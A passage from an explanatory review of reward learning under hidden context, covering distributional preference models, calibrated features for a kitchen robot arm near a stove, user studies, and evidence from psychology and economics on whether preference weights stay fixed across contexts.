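However, the theorem covers only actions that are unsafe in every context, such as swinging the arm into a person. It doesn't cover moving the gripper near the stove, which is dangerous only when the stove is hot. Without a record of the heat, safe and dangerous passes are the same action in the data, which can hide the hazard.

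### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, which predicts a distribution of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. One version predicts the mean and variance of a bell curve. Another, the categorical version, predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores (ten in their experiments). Training adjusts these predictions so that a score drawn at random from the preferred option's distribution is likely to exceed one drawn from the other option's.

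A spread in an option's value can be detected from its win rates. Suppose the kitchen had two more routes, one always worth 0.5 and one always worth −5. The near route would beat each of them 80% of the time, because it is better than both when the stove is cold and worse than both when it is hot. The far route, always worth 0, would always lose to the first and always beat the second. An option whose win rate hardly depends on its opponent probably has a wide spread. With only the original two routes, we could not tell which one varied.

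To measure how much hidden context matters across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues borrow the explained-variance statistic from regression:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each option)

A value near 1 means that the recorded features account for almost all the variation in worth, and a low value suggests that something is missing. The formula gives about 0.04 for the true values of the original two routes. A low value can persist however many comparisons the engineers collect, because the statistic does not measure uncertainty from too little data.

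A cautious system can also use the spread to make decisions, by maximising a low percentile instead of the mean. It could use the first percentile, which is the score that an option exceeds 99% of the time. This is −10 for the near route, so the robot would choose the far route. The choice of percentile matters, though, because if the stove were hot in only one comparison out of 200, the true first percentile would be 1 and the robot would go back to the near route.

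### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiment

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a public dataset of chatbot conversations. People had judged half of the pairs of answers by which was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The team trained reward models, based on the small language model LLAMA-2-7B, on these judgements without including which standard applied to each pair. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair contained a safe answer and a harmful one.

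| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
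| Categorical, using the 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the low percentile of the predicted spread. When judged by their means, both new models did slightly worse on jailbreaks than the standard one. In the categorical version, using the low percentile cut the failures from 60 pairs to 25 and left helpfulness accuracy unchanged at 66.2%. The standard model trained on both kinds of label failed on 47 pairs, but its helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points higher. Harmful answers tended to have wide spreads because they scored well on one criterion and badly on the other.

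The r² statistic was also lower on the mixture, as expected. For the mean-and-variance model it was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical model it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. An engineer with just one dataset and one r² value would struggle to interpret it, since the first model's value for mixed standards, 0.53, was the same as the second model's value for the harmlessness standard alone.

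The conflict in the data was partly artificial. With the original labels, the models could infer from the prompt which standard applied, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite standard. This made the experiment a cleaner test of hidden context, but weaker evidence of how much hidden context ordinary datasets contain. The need to relabel also shows that unrecorded context does little harm when the model can infer it from the recorded data.

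The evidence for the mean-and-variance method is weaker when the disagreement comes from real people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot answers. The judges' preferences conflicted in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, more often because of differences in taste or ambiguous requests than because of errors. On these datasets, the original mean-and-variance method picked the answer people preferred only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 65% to 68% for standard reward models. It scored 0.55 and 0.57 at distinguishing pairs that divided people from pairs they agreed on, where 0.5 is guessing. Standard models scored slightly below 0.5.

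Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to the assumption that the two scores in a comparison vary independently, when people tend to judge similar answers alike. Their version drops this assumption and also uses ties and the annotators' statements of whether a preference was slight or significant. Accuracy rose to 66% and 68%, and the detection scores rose to 0.62 and 0.58. Some of the gain may therefore come from asking people how strongly they felt, which recovers a little of the information that a bare comparison leaves out.

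Their findings also suggest a drawback to scoring answers cautiously, by a low percentile. Many of the disagreements were about length or formatting, and this method penalizes an answer that divides people over bullet points in the same way as one that divides them over safety.

### A spread does not say whether the stove is hot

In the stove example, a robot that follows the standard learned reward takes the near route every time and averages −1.2 per trip. A robot that uses the low percentile takes the far route every time and averages 0. A robot that knew the heat would take the near route when the stove was cold and the far route when it was hot, averaging 0.8. Using the low percentile prevents the damage, but the robot makes an unnecessary detour on the four trips out of five when the stove is cold.

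In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) also object that distributional models leave the context implicit and the right answer therefore undetermined. They instead supply the missing context as text.

Collecting more data from each person can recover part of the missing information. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person can reveal the mix of types in the population. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

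The same approach could work for occasions in the kitchen. Suppose that on each occasion the person compares the near route with both the far route and the route worth −5. The stove is hot on 20% of occasions, and the near route then loses both comparisons. If its losses were independent mistakes, it would lose both 4% of the time. The engineers could infer from that difference that there are two kinds of occasion, and how common each one is. On a new trip, the robot would still need a new answer from the person, or a thermometer, to know which kind of occasion it was.

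## How can a robot learn the effect of context while high-level preferences stay fixed?

A robot could measure a stove's heat with a thermometer, but it would still have to learn what that heat means to the person it works for. One person may want the arm to keep well away as soon as a burner is on, while another may not mind until the burner glows. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues propose learning these effects of context separately from the person's priorities. Their robot first asks how circumstances affect each feature, one feature at a time. It then asks which situations the person prefers overall and uses the answers to set the weight of each feature. If the priorities change later, because the person is in a hurry or has a new task for the robot, the robot needs new weights but can keep what it learned about the stove.

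### Calibrated features

Plain distance from the stove is a *base feature*, which depends only on where things are. A *calibrated feature* is the output of a learned function with two inputs, the value of the base feature and the whole state. The output lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the arm fully respects the person's wishes about the stove, and 0 means that it doesn't respect them at all. The reward for the kitchen example is then:

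R = w_d × g(distance, state) + w_e × efficiency

Here g is the learned function for stove distance. Efficiency enters unchanged because context doesn't affect it in this example. The person can tell the robot that a feature doesn't depend on context, and the robot then asks no context questions about it.

Each g is a small neural network with three layers of 32 units. It has to learn from the person's answers that heat matters for stove distance but the fullness of the cup doesn't.

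The network returns a reshaped distance rather than a separate rating of how important distance is. The reshaped distance can have a threshold that moves with the heat, whereas multiplying distance by heat can only make a straight line steeper. For example, 30 centimetres can be plenty beside a warm stove but too little beside a hot one.

### The two routes with a calibrated feature

To simulate people's answers, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues wrote functions of this kind by hand. With d for the distance and h for the heat, both from 0 to 1, their function for the stove is:

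g = 1 if h = 0

g = (d + 1)² + 2(h − 1)² − 3 otherwise, limited to the range from 0 to 1

With the stove off, every distance is equally good. With the stove at half heat, the near route (d = 0.3) gives 1.69 + 0.5 − 3 = −0.81, which the limit raises to 0. The far route (d = 0.9) gives 3.61 + 0.5 − 3 = 1.11, which the limit lowers to 1. The method scores single states, so one state stands for each route here. With both weights at 1, the scores are:

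| Stove heat | g, near route | g, far route | Near route scores | Far route scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.61 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.61 + 0.5 = 1.11 |

The robot takes the near route when the stove is off and the far route when it is on. The weights are the same in every row, even though no fixed weights on plain distance and efficiency could produce both choices. The robot switches routes at a heat of only about 0.02, so this simulated person is cautious.

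The same function works for someone who agrees about what counts as keeping a proper distance from the stove but cares less about it. With a weight of 2 on stove distance and 8 on efficiency, the near route scores higher at all three temperatures, by 9.2 to 6, 7.2 to 6 and 7.2 to 5.22.

Weights in between can produce odd behaviour. With a weight of 1 on stove distance and 2 on efficiency, the far route wins by 2 to 1.8 at half heat, but the near route wins by 1.8 to 1.61 at full heat. The robot would avoid a warm stove but pass close to a red-hot one. This happens because the near route's stove-distance value reaches its floor of 0 at half heat and can't fall further, while the far route's value is still dropping. The researchers chose this curve for their simulations, and a curve learned from real answers could be better. But any feature confined to the range from 0 to 1 has a floor, so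 ignoring the stove can lower a route's reward by at most the weight w_d. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues impose the range to keep training stable and note that the features could take larger values in general.

### Asking about one feature at a time

To learn g, the robot uses *contextual feature queries*. Each one shows the person two states and asks in which of them the arm better respects a single feature, such as stove distance, given the circumstances. The person can choose either state or answer that they are equal. The two states may differ in the arm's position, in the heat of the stove, or in both. Someone who followed the simulated function exactly would answer like this:

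| State 1 | State 2 | g in each | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.3, stove off | d = 0.9, stove off | 1 and 1 | Equal |
| d = 0.3, half heat | d = 0.9, half heat | 0 and 1 | State 2 |
| d = 0.3, stove off | d = 0.9, full heat | 1 and 0.61 | State 1 |

In the last row, the person picks the state where the arm is much closer to the stove. If only distance mattered, they would have picked the other state, so this answer is direct evidence that heat matters.

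The answers also don't depend on the person's priorities. A cautious cook and a hurried one may disagree about which route the arm should take past a hot stove, but they can still agree about which route keeps a better distance from it. An ordinary preference question mixes the person's priorities with the effect of context. If someone picks the near route past a lukewarm stove, they may think that lukewarm stoves are harmless, or they may be in a hurry.

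The robot learns from "equal" answers that 20 centimetres and two metres from the stove are equally acceptable when there is no heat to avoid. The network also learns from them what to ignore, since two states that differ only in how full the cup is should be rated equal for stove distance.

### Turning the answers into a feature

Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula with g in place of the reward. If P is the resulting probability that the person picks state 1, the penalty for each answer is:

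penalty = −y ln P − (1 − y) ln(1 − P)

The label y is 1 if the person picked state 1, 0 if they picked state 2, and 0.5 if they answered "equal". For an "equal" answer, the penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when P is 0.5, which means that the two outputs match. An output gap of 1 in either direction raises the penalty only slightly, to 0.81. In training, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues multiply the penalties for "equal" answers by 10, a factor they chose by tuning.

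For the other answers, a larger gap in the right direction always lowers the penalty, so the outputs could keep growing. A small extra penalty on the squares of the outputs limits this growth.

In training the outputs can be any positive numbers. Afterwards, the program rescales them using the lowest and highest outputs that it met during training:

calibrated value = (output − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

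Each feature's outputs need rescaling because comparisons depend only on differences. One feature's raw outputs might run from 0 to 3 and another's from 0 to 12, and a weight of 1 would then mean something different for each. If a feature's outputs ran from 0.4 to 5.4, rescaling would turn an output of 2.9 into 0.5.

Comparisons recover the order of states better than their exact values, so the error in the learned values stayed above zero in the simulations. The error was larger for features that change sharply, such as distance from a person, than for smoother ones.

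### Learning the weights

The robot then freezes the calibrated features and asks ordinary preference questions, in which the person picks the state they like better overall. It only has to learn the weights, of which there are two in the kitchen example and three in the simulations.

What the robot learns from an answer depends on how hot the stove is. With the stove off, the stove feature is 1 for both routes, so choosing the near route shows that the person values efficiency but doesn't show how much they care about the stove. With the stove at half heat, choosing the far route shows that w_d is probably larger than 0.4 w_e. Because g already accounts for temperature, the robot can apply that knowledge at other temperatures, even if the person answered every question with the stove at half heat. With an unstructured reward model, answers collected at one temperature don't determine what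 the person prefers at others.

### Tests with simulated people

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm at a table, in three environments. The arm carried a block of varying weight in the first, a cup of varying fullness in the second, and a utensil of varying sharpness in the third. Each environment had three features. The two circumstances that could matter were the heat of the stove and the weight, fullness or sharpness of the carried object.

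The simulated people's rewards were weighted sums of hand-written calibrated features. Each weight was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives 125 possible rewards per environment. The researchers kept ten of these for testing. A learned reward's accuracy was the share of unseen pairs of states that it ranked correctly, so random guessing would score about 50%.

The main baselines were *multi-task* models, in which a shared network first learns from comparisons made under 10, 25 or 50 different sets of weights. The network can learn whatever these comparisons have in common, including the effects of context, and each new reward then builds on it. A simpler baseline started from a single set of weights. Every method received the same number of preparatory comparisons, 100 if one feature depended on context and 300 if all three did, and then had to learn each test reward from a handful more.

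| Environment | Features affected by context | Calibrated, 5 comparisons | Best competitor, 5 | Calibrated, 10 comparisons | Best competitor, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Stove distance only | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Cup | Stove distance only | 74.7% | 65.3% | 81.3% | 69.2% |
| Utensil | Stove distance only | 85.5% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 78.3% |
| Block | All three | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
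| Cup | All three | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil | All three | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

The top row shows the largest gain, a difference in percentage points that the paper rounds to 15%. The June 2025 preprint and the version published at a human-robot interaction conference in March 2026 both give it as the headline figure. After five comparisons, the average lead was 11.7 points over all nine settings in which one feature depended on context, and 6.6 points when all three features did.

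The lead probably narrowed for two reasons. First, the multi-task models had 300 preparatory comparisons to learn from instead of 100, so a model trained on 50 sets of weights had six comparisons per set rather than two. Second, the calibrated features lost an advantage they had when only one feature depended on context. In that case, the method was given the context-dependent feature and used all 100 questions on it, while the competing models had to identify it from their data.

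Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also report that their method needed a tenth as many preference comparisons to reach the same accuracy. That figure excludes preparation. Suppose each method uses 100 comparisons in preparation, and then learning each reward takes five more with calibrated features or 50 more with a competitor. One reward takes 105 comparisons in total instead of 150, a modest saving. Ten rewards built on the same preparation take 150 instead of 600. The method is therefore most useful to someone who gives the robot many tasks.

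The comparison gave the competing methods an advantage, because they could use a more flexible formula for the final reward, but it also slightly favoured the calibrated features. When a simulated person answered "equal" to a preference question, the researchers discarded the answer and asked another question, without counting the discarded one, because this improved their method's results. Such ties were probably too rare to matter much, since they made up about 4% of the test pairs.

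A more serious reservation is that the simulated people were built to match the method's assumptions. Their priorities were fixed weights, and each circumstance acted on one feature at a time through a separate curve. The calibrated features had this structure built in, while the competing methods had to learn it from the data. The results therefore show how much data the structure saves if it is correct, but not whether real people's preferences have that structure.

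The simulated people were also unusually consistent. They picked the better of two states 88% of the time when the values differed by 0.1, and 98% of the time when they differed by 0.2. The stove, the laptop and the person never moved, so the experiments did not test whether the learned features still work in a rearranged kitchen. None of the competing methods was a weighted sum with hand-made products such as distance × heat. An engineer who already knows that heat is what matters might do about as well with one.

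### Twelve people teach their own preferences

Real people have to be able to answer the questions. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues invited 12 people, aged 22 to 65, to sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. Each participant practised on 50 questions, then answered 100 about how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person and 100 about how a stove's heat should affect the robot's distance from the stove. According to the instructions, 100 questions would take eight to ten minutes.

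The researchers trained three versions of each calibrated feature, on the first 25, the first 50 and all 100 answers. Participants then explored these versions and the plain distance, all unlabelled, on a screen that coloured thousands of possible positions of the robot's hand by their value. A slider changed the heat or the sharpness. Participants rated how well each option matched their preference, on a scale from 4 to 28, and ranked the four from best (1) to worst (4).

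| Answers used | Rating, stove distance | Rating, distance from person | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain distance) | 13.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 18.3 | 20.5 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 22.6 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 1.8 |

Participants rated all three calibrated versions significantly above the plain distance, and the version trained on 50 answers significantly above the one trained on 25. Another 50 answers added little. The 25-answer version did less well in the rankings than in the ratings. For the stove, its average rank was 3.08, the same as plain distance. At 50 questions per feature, teaching three features would take roughly 15 minutes.

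This is good evidence that people can answer contextual feature queries and recognise their own wishes in the result, but weaker evidence for the method as a whole. The participants did not teach any weights, and they judged coloured maps of positions rather than a robot at work. The only alternative ignored context, and the instructions had just asked participants to think about it. The study also included no version trained on ordinary preference questions, so it can't show that feature questions make better use of a person's time.

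Before answering, each participant wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted. For the stove, seven gave some version of "the hotter, the further away". The other five each wanted something different:

- One wanted the hand at least half the width of the counter away whenever the stove was on at all.
- Another described a circle around the stove that the hand should stay out of, and did not care where it went beyond that.
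- A third wanted more distance with more heat, except when the robot was holding a spatula.

At least one participant wanted the robot to stay out of the space directly above the stove even when the stove was off. Six participants shared a general preference about the distance between utensils and people, and the other six had five variants of it among them.

The learned features carry over from one task to the next for the same person, but because people differ in this way, a household with three cooks may need three versions of the stove feature. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest that a robot could start from a common preference and adjust it to the individual. The adjustment has to be able to use the whole state, because for the participant who made the spatula exception, stove distance depended on the utensil as well as on the heat.

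### When random questions miss the cold stove

Random sampling unsurprisingly left some of the learned features varying with distance when the stove was off. The simulated heat could be any number between 0 and 1, so it was almost never exactly 0, which is where the hand-written function jumps. For an arm directly over the stove, the function gives 1 when the stove is off and about 0 when it is barely warm. The network therefore had hardly any examples with the stove off, where distance stops mattering.

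Forsey-Smerek and colleagues did not see the same failure in the user study, where the stove had eight evenly spaced settings, including "off". If each setting was equally likely, about 23% of random pairs included a stove that was off. Engineers who know which settings are special can include them.

The problem returns when a feature changes only in a small part of the possible states. With a full cup, the simulated person wanted the widest possible distance from the laptop, so nearly every position was equally bad. The learned feature gave low values almost everywhere and didn't pick out the few good positions. The researchers suggest choosing questions more cleverly or collecting many answers within one important context, for example with a *feature trace*. In a feature trace, a person guides the arm from a place where a feature is strong to one where it is weak. Every pair of points along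 the path counts as a comparison, so ten points provide 45.

Andreea Bobu, a co-author of the calibrated-features paper, has since worked on how a robot can find out what a person's demonstrations left out (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026, *Robots That Know What to Ask*). People who show a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pay little attention to the laptop. Neglected features vary much more between demonstrations than features a person controls carefully. The robot compares this variation with what it expects from simulations, names the feature it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations that take that feature into account.

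In a test with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation raised the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable reward. Demonstrations given without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. The gain depended on the program treating the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about the feature the robot had named. When the program treated all demonstrations alike, those given after an explanation also lowered the reward, by 0.017.

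A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with preference comparisons. The robot keeps its weight estimates for the features the person taught well, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of movements whose comparison should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. That uncertainty is now mostly about the neglected features, so the questions are too.

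One of the two simulated scenes has an arm carrying a utensil past a stove and a person. After five questions, the learned reward was on average 13.0% better than with standard question selection, across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. After ten questions, it was 11.3% better. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene. In a study with 12 people, the better starting estimates and an explanation of what to focus on each improved the learned reward, and worked best together. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features in that study, so it did not test what happens when the robot misjudges them.

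The follow-up also helps explain why contextual feature queries need a second stage. In simulations with one neglected feature, telling people to look only at that feature helped for the first few questions, but then the learned reward got worse. The answers showed what people wanted from that feature but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues avoid the problem by never using single-feature answers to set the weights.

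These methods only partly solve the coverage problem, because they check for neglected features but not for neglected contexts. The stove in Merker and colleagues' scene has no temperature, and adding one could even cause a false alarm in the test for variation. Suppose a person gives ten careful demonstrations, passing the stove at a distance of 0.3 whenever it is cold and 0.9 whenever it is hot. Stove distance then varies widely across the demonstrations, so the robot could conclude that the person had neglected it, even though they had taught it perfectly. Measuring the variation separately for hot and cold stoves would remove the false alarm, but the robot would first have to know to separate the demonstrations by temperature.

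A robot can also gather evidence about circumstances by letting people change them. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) keep the robot's motion fixed while a person rearranges the scene. Pushing a robot's arm alters many features at once, so the reason for the push is often unclear. If the person moves only one object, the reason must lie with that object. The paper reports that such edits can teach preferences about the relations between objects and about their attributes, such as the heat of a stove or the fullness of a cup. People can't express these preferences by moving the robot.

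### Where the features come from

A contextual feature query only makes sense if the person understands the feature. People can say in which state a robot better respects its distance from the stove, but not in which state it better respects the fourth output of a neural network. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore need a list of meaningful base features to start with, and they suggest that language models could provide it.

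*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ALGAE, a method that learns a reward from a person's demonstrations by alternating between two steps. First, a language model proposes a feature that could help explain the demonstrations, so the person does not have to name any. A standard algorithm then finds weights for the features collected so far. If the resulting reward still fails to account for what the person did, the language model proposes another feature. In simulated and real environments, ALGAE learned rewards that generalised to new situations from a small number of demonstrations.

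The method also has limitations. In the experiments, Peng and colleagues used the true features to judge whether the robot had completed the task, which nobody could do in a real kitchen. They also acknowledge that the method works only when the behaviour the language model predicts matches what the person wants.

ALGAE can add features but not revise them. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that can do both in response to spoken-style corrections. After a complaint about coffee near a laptop, it can add the laptop as something to avoid, broaden that feature to cover all electronics, and remove a feature for a bowl that no longer matters. One set of tests used small grid worlds, including a kitchen with a hot stove and kettle, and scored behaviour from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). ALGAE scored 1.00 when the correction called only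 for a new feature, but 0.59 when it called for broadening an existing one.

A language model could also propose a feature that already includes the context, such as heat exposure, defined as heat × (1 − distance). The robot would then need no contextual feature queries, but the formula would be based on the language model's prediction of what people usually want. That prediction might be close for the seven participants who wanted more distance with more heat, but it would be wrong for the one who wanted the hand kept out of the space above a cold stove, because the product is zero at every distance when the heat is zero.

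## Do high-level preferences really stay fixed when the context changes?

The savings from calibrated features depend on the assumption that heat changes how much stove distance matters but not people's trade-off between safety and efficiency. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues built this assumption into their simulated people, and their 12 human participants taught features but no weights, so neither experiment could have tested it. The evidence has to come from psychology and economics, where researchers have argued about similar assumptions for decades.

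### The case for stable weights

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues cite a hypothesis from *The hierarchical construction of value* (O'Doherty, Rutishauser and Iigaya, 2021) that people construct an option's value when they have to decide. On this view, the brain represents the option's features at several levels of abstraction, then weights and combines them into a single judgement.

Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with paintings in *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*. Six people each rated 1,000 different paintings from 0 to 3 in a brain scanner over four days. Software measured simple features such as average hue and brightness, and thirteen people with experience in art scored four abstract features, including how concrete and how dynamic each painting was. For every participant, a weighted sum of these features with one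 fixed set of weights predicted the ratings significantly better than chance. A deep neural network working from the images was about as accurate.

The experiment supports weighted sums, but it gives little evidence about whether the weights stay the same when the context changes. Iigaya and colleagues assumed that each person's weights were fixed, and they showed every painting alone on the same kind of screen. They also write that a thing's value depends on a person's motivational state and on the context in which it appears. A closer test of the kitchen assumption would be to ask the same people to choose paintings for a bedroom and then for an office, and check whether one set of weights predicted both sets of choices.

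The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) made a more ambitious version of the assumption in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed holding tastes constant and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes, skills and other circumstances. In their theory, people value things they produce for themselves from market goods, time and skill, rather than valuing the goods directly.

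Stigler and Becker's main example is music. They argue that people who listen to a lot of good music tend to want more of it because listening builds skill, so each hour produces more appreciation, and not because their tastes change. Suppose an hour of listening gives a beginner 1 unit of appreciation and an experienced listener 3, each unit is worth 2 to both of them, and an hour's walk is worth 4. The beginner chooses the walk, since the music is worth only 2, and the experienced listener chooses the music, which is worth 6. The value of a unit of appreciation works like a weight in a reward function, and skill works like the heat of the stove.

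The account also extends to heroin, where past use reduces the euphoria that a dose produces. An addict may then use more of the drug while getting less euphoria from it. The theory implies that a price rise will reduce addicts' use of harmful goods like heroin less than it reduces the use of goods that become more enjoyable with practice. Because predictions like this can turn out to be wrong, the theory does more than redescribe behaviour.

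Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof". They recommend it because an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to taste usually stops looking for a cause, and they want it judged by the results it produces. They also hold that tastes differ little between people. Learning each person's weights separately doesn't depend on this claim, and the varied wishes of the 12 participants fit poorly with it.

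### The options on offer can change the trade-off

The best-known evidence against stable trade-offs comes from experiments on shopping. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, showed 106 people two Minolta cameras, priced at $169.99 and $239.99, and half chose each one. Another 115 people saw the same two cameras and a third at $469.99. In this group, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive.

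Adding the expensive camera cut the cheapest camera's share by more than half. If each camera had a fixed score and people chose by the version of the Bradley-Terry model that handles several options, the first two cameras would have stayed equally popular, with about 39.5% each. Because people's tastes vary, a new camera could take more buyers from one than from the other, but an expensive one should take them mainly from the middle camera, which is closest to it in price. The pattern also appeared when people had looked through five cameras beforehand, so they were not just learning what was on the market.

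When a robot asks people to compare only two routes at a time, it avoids the influence of a third option, but earlier questions can still affect their answers. Simonson and Tversky tested this effect with gifts made up of cash and coupons for books or compact discs. About half of the 100 participants first made three choices in which each extra coupon cost them $5 in cash, while for the rest it cost $15. Everyone then made the same two choices at $10 per coupon, such as $47 and five coupons against $37 and six. After the $5 choices, 73% took the gift with more cash, compared with 47% after the $15 choices.

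This result is more troubling for reward learning than the camera result. Both groups chose between the same final gifts, with the same features, but they traded one feature for the other at different rates. In a similar experiment with computers, the participants could have inferred a fair price for memory from the earlier options. Simonson and Tversky find the gift result harder to explain that way. If people treat routes as they treat gifts, a robot that first asks about routes where a little extra distance from the stove adds a lot of time will make later detours seem more worthwhile. The person will accept more of them, and the robot will learn too large a weight on distance.

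Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, turned these findings into a model in which each option's value is the sum of two parts. The first uses weights that depend on the background, such as options the person has seen before. The second comes from comparing the option with the alternatives on offer. The model therefore allows the change in weights that calibrated features rule out.

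The size of context effects depends on how researchers ask about preferences. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences ...* (Lee, Mazar and Morewedge, 2026) reports 22 studies. In one, 400 people compared a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away with a four-star restaurant 15 minutes away. Some of them also saw a decoy, a one-star restaurant 15 minutes away that was plainly worse than the four-star one. Among people who chose a restaurant, the decoy raised the four-star restaurant's share from 33% to 63%. Others stated how much they would pay for dinner at each restaurant, and the proportion who would pay more at the four-star one rose only from 2% to 6%.

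Their explanation is that naming a price makes people think of what similar things cost elsewhere, which weakens the influence of the options in front of them. They also note that several attempts to replicate context effects, including the decoy effect, have failed. So the laboratory results don't show that people lack stable preferences altogether. But the stable prices are not entirely reassuring. Even without a decoy, a third of people chose the nearer restaurant, yet almost nobody would pay more for it, so asking for a price seems to have changed how much the star rating counted. Asking for prices also wouldn't help much in the kitchen, because the method works only when the options have features that go with market prices, and routes past a stove have none.

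Shopping experiments also vary a different kind of context, namely which options are available. A person could be swayed by decoys and still apply the same priorities to hot and cold stoves. Sometimes a new option changes a choice for good reason. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016) recounts an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but declines when the offer is tea or cocaine, because he has learned something about his host from the added option.

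### Judgements that hold in all circumstances

Sen also drew a distinction that helps clarify the assumption. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), he called a person's value judgement *basic* if it is meant to apply in all conceivable circumstances, and *non-basic* otherwise. Suppose someone says that a rise in national income improves the economic situation. If they would not say this in a case where the poor had become much poorer, the judgement is non-basic.

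"The arm should stay away from the stove" is a non-basic judgement for anyone who would drop it on hearing that the stove is cold. That person would still believe that "avoiding damage matters more than saving a few seconds", which is why Forsey-Smerek and colleagues put this second judgement in the weights. However, Sen pointed out that we can only ever prove a judgement non-basic. One circumstance in which the person abandons it is enough to prove that, whereas proving it basic would mean checking every possible circumstance.

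A kitchen robot's weights only need to hold in the circumstances it will meet, such as different stove temperatures, so they don't have to be basic judgements. Engineers can check those circumstances for exceptions.

### One set of choices, two descriptions

Looking for exceptions is harder than it sounds. Take the earlier reward that multiplies heat by distance:

R = 5 × heat × distance + 5 × efficiency

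It has two readings:

- **The weight changes.** The feature is plain distance, and its weight is 5 × heat. The person cares more about distance when the stove is hotter.
- **The feature changes.** The weight is always 5, and the feature is heat × distance. The person's priorities are constant, and heat changes what a given distance contributes.

Each route's score at any given temperature is the same under both readings, so the probability of each possible answer to a preference question is also the same. Even a million comparisons could not show which reading is true. Economists and statisticians call this an identification problem.

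The same ambiguity affects real choices. In another experiment by Lee and colleagues, people chose between two macarons sooner and three a week later. 43% chose to wait for three when the earlier delivery was immediate, compared with 88% when the deliveries were 51 and 52 weeks away. The extra wait was a week in both cases, so a fixed weight on the number of weeks can't explain the change. People may put less weight on waiting when both dates are remote, or the weight may be constant and a week may feel shorter when it is a year away.

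Any context-dependent weight can be rewritten as a context-dependent feature by moving the varying part into the feature. The reverse works only if the weight may also depend on the feature's own value. For example, a weight on distance that depends only on heat cannot produce a safe distance that changes with heat. A safe distance that does change with heat is evidence that the distance feature needs reshaping, but it doesn't show that the other priorities stayed constant.

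The choice of description makes no difference for a robot that always does the same task for the same person. It matters when the person is in a hurry and the robot reuses what it learned on a calmer day.

### How to tell them apart

One way to tell whether context has changed the feature or only how much a person cares about it is to ask about the feature by itself, as contextual feature queries do. With the stove off, someone who thinks of the feature as plain distance from the stove would say that a far position respects it better than a near one, even if they care little about it at that moment. If the feature depends on heat for them, they would call the two positions equal.

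People may answer "equal" because distance from a cold stove doesn't matter to them, but that confuses the feature with its weight. The simulated people in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study could not make this mistake, because their answers came directly from the true feature. With real people, researchers could ask someone the same feature questions once when they are relaxed and once when they are rushed. If the answers stayed the same while the person's preferences between routes shifted, that would be good evidence that people can separate a feature from its weight.

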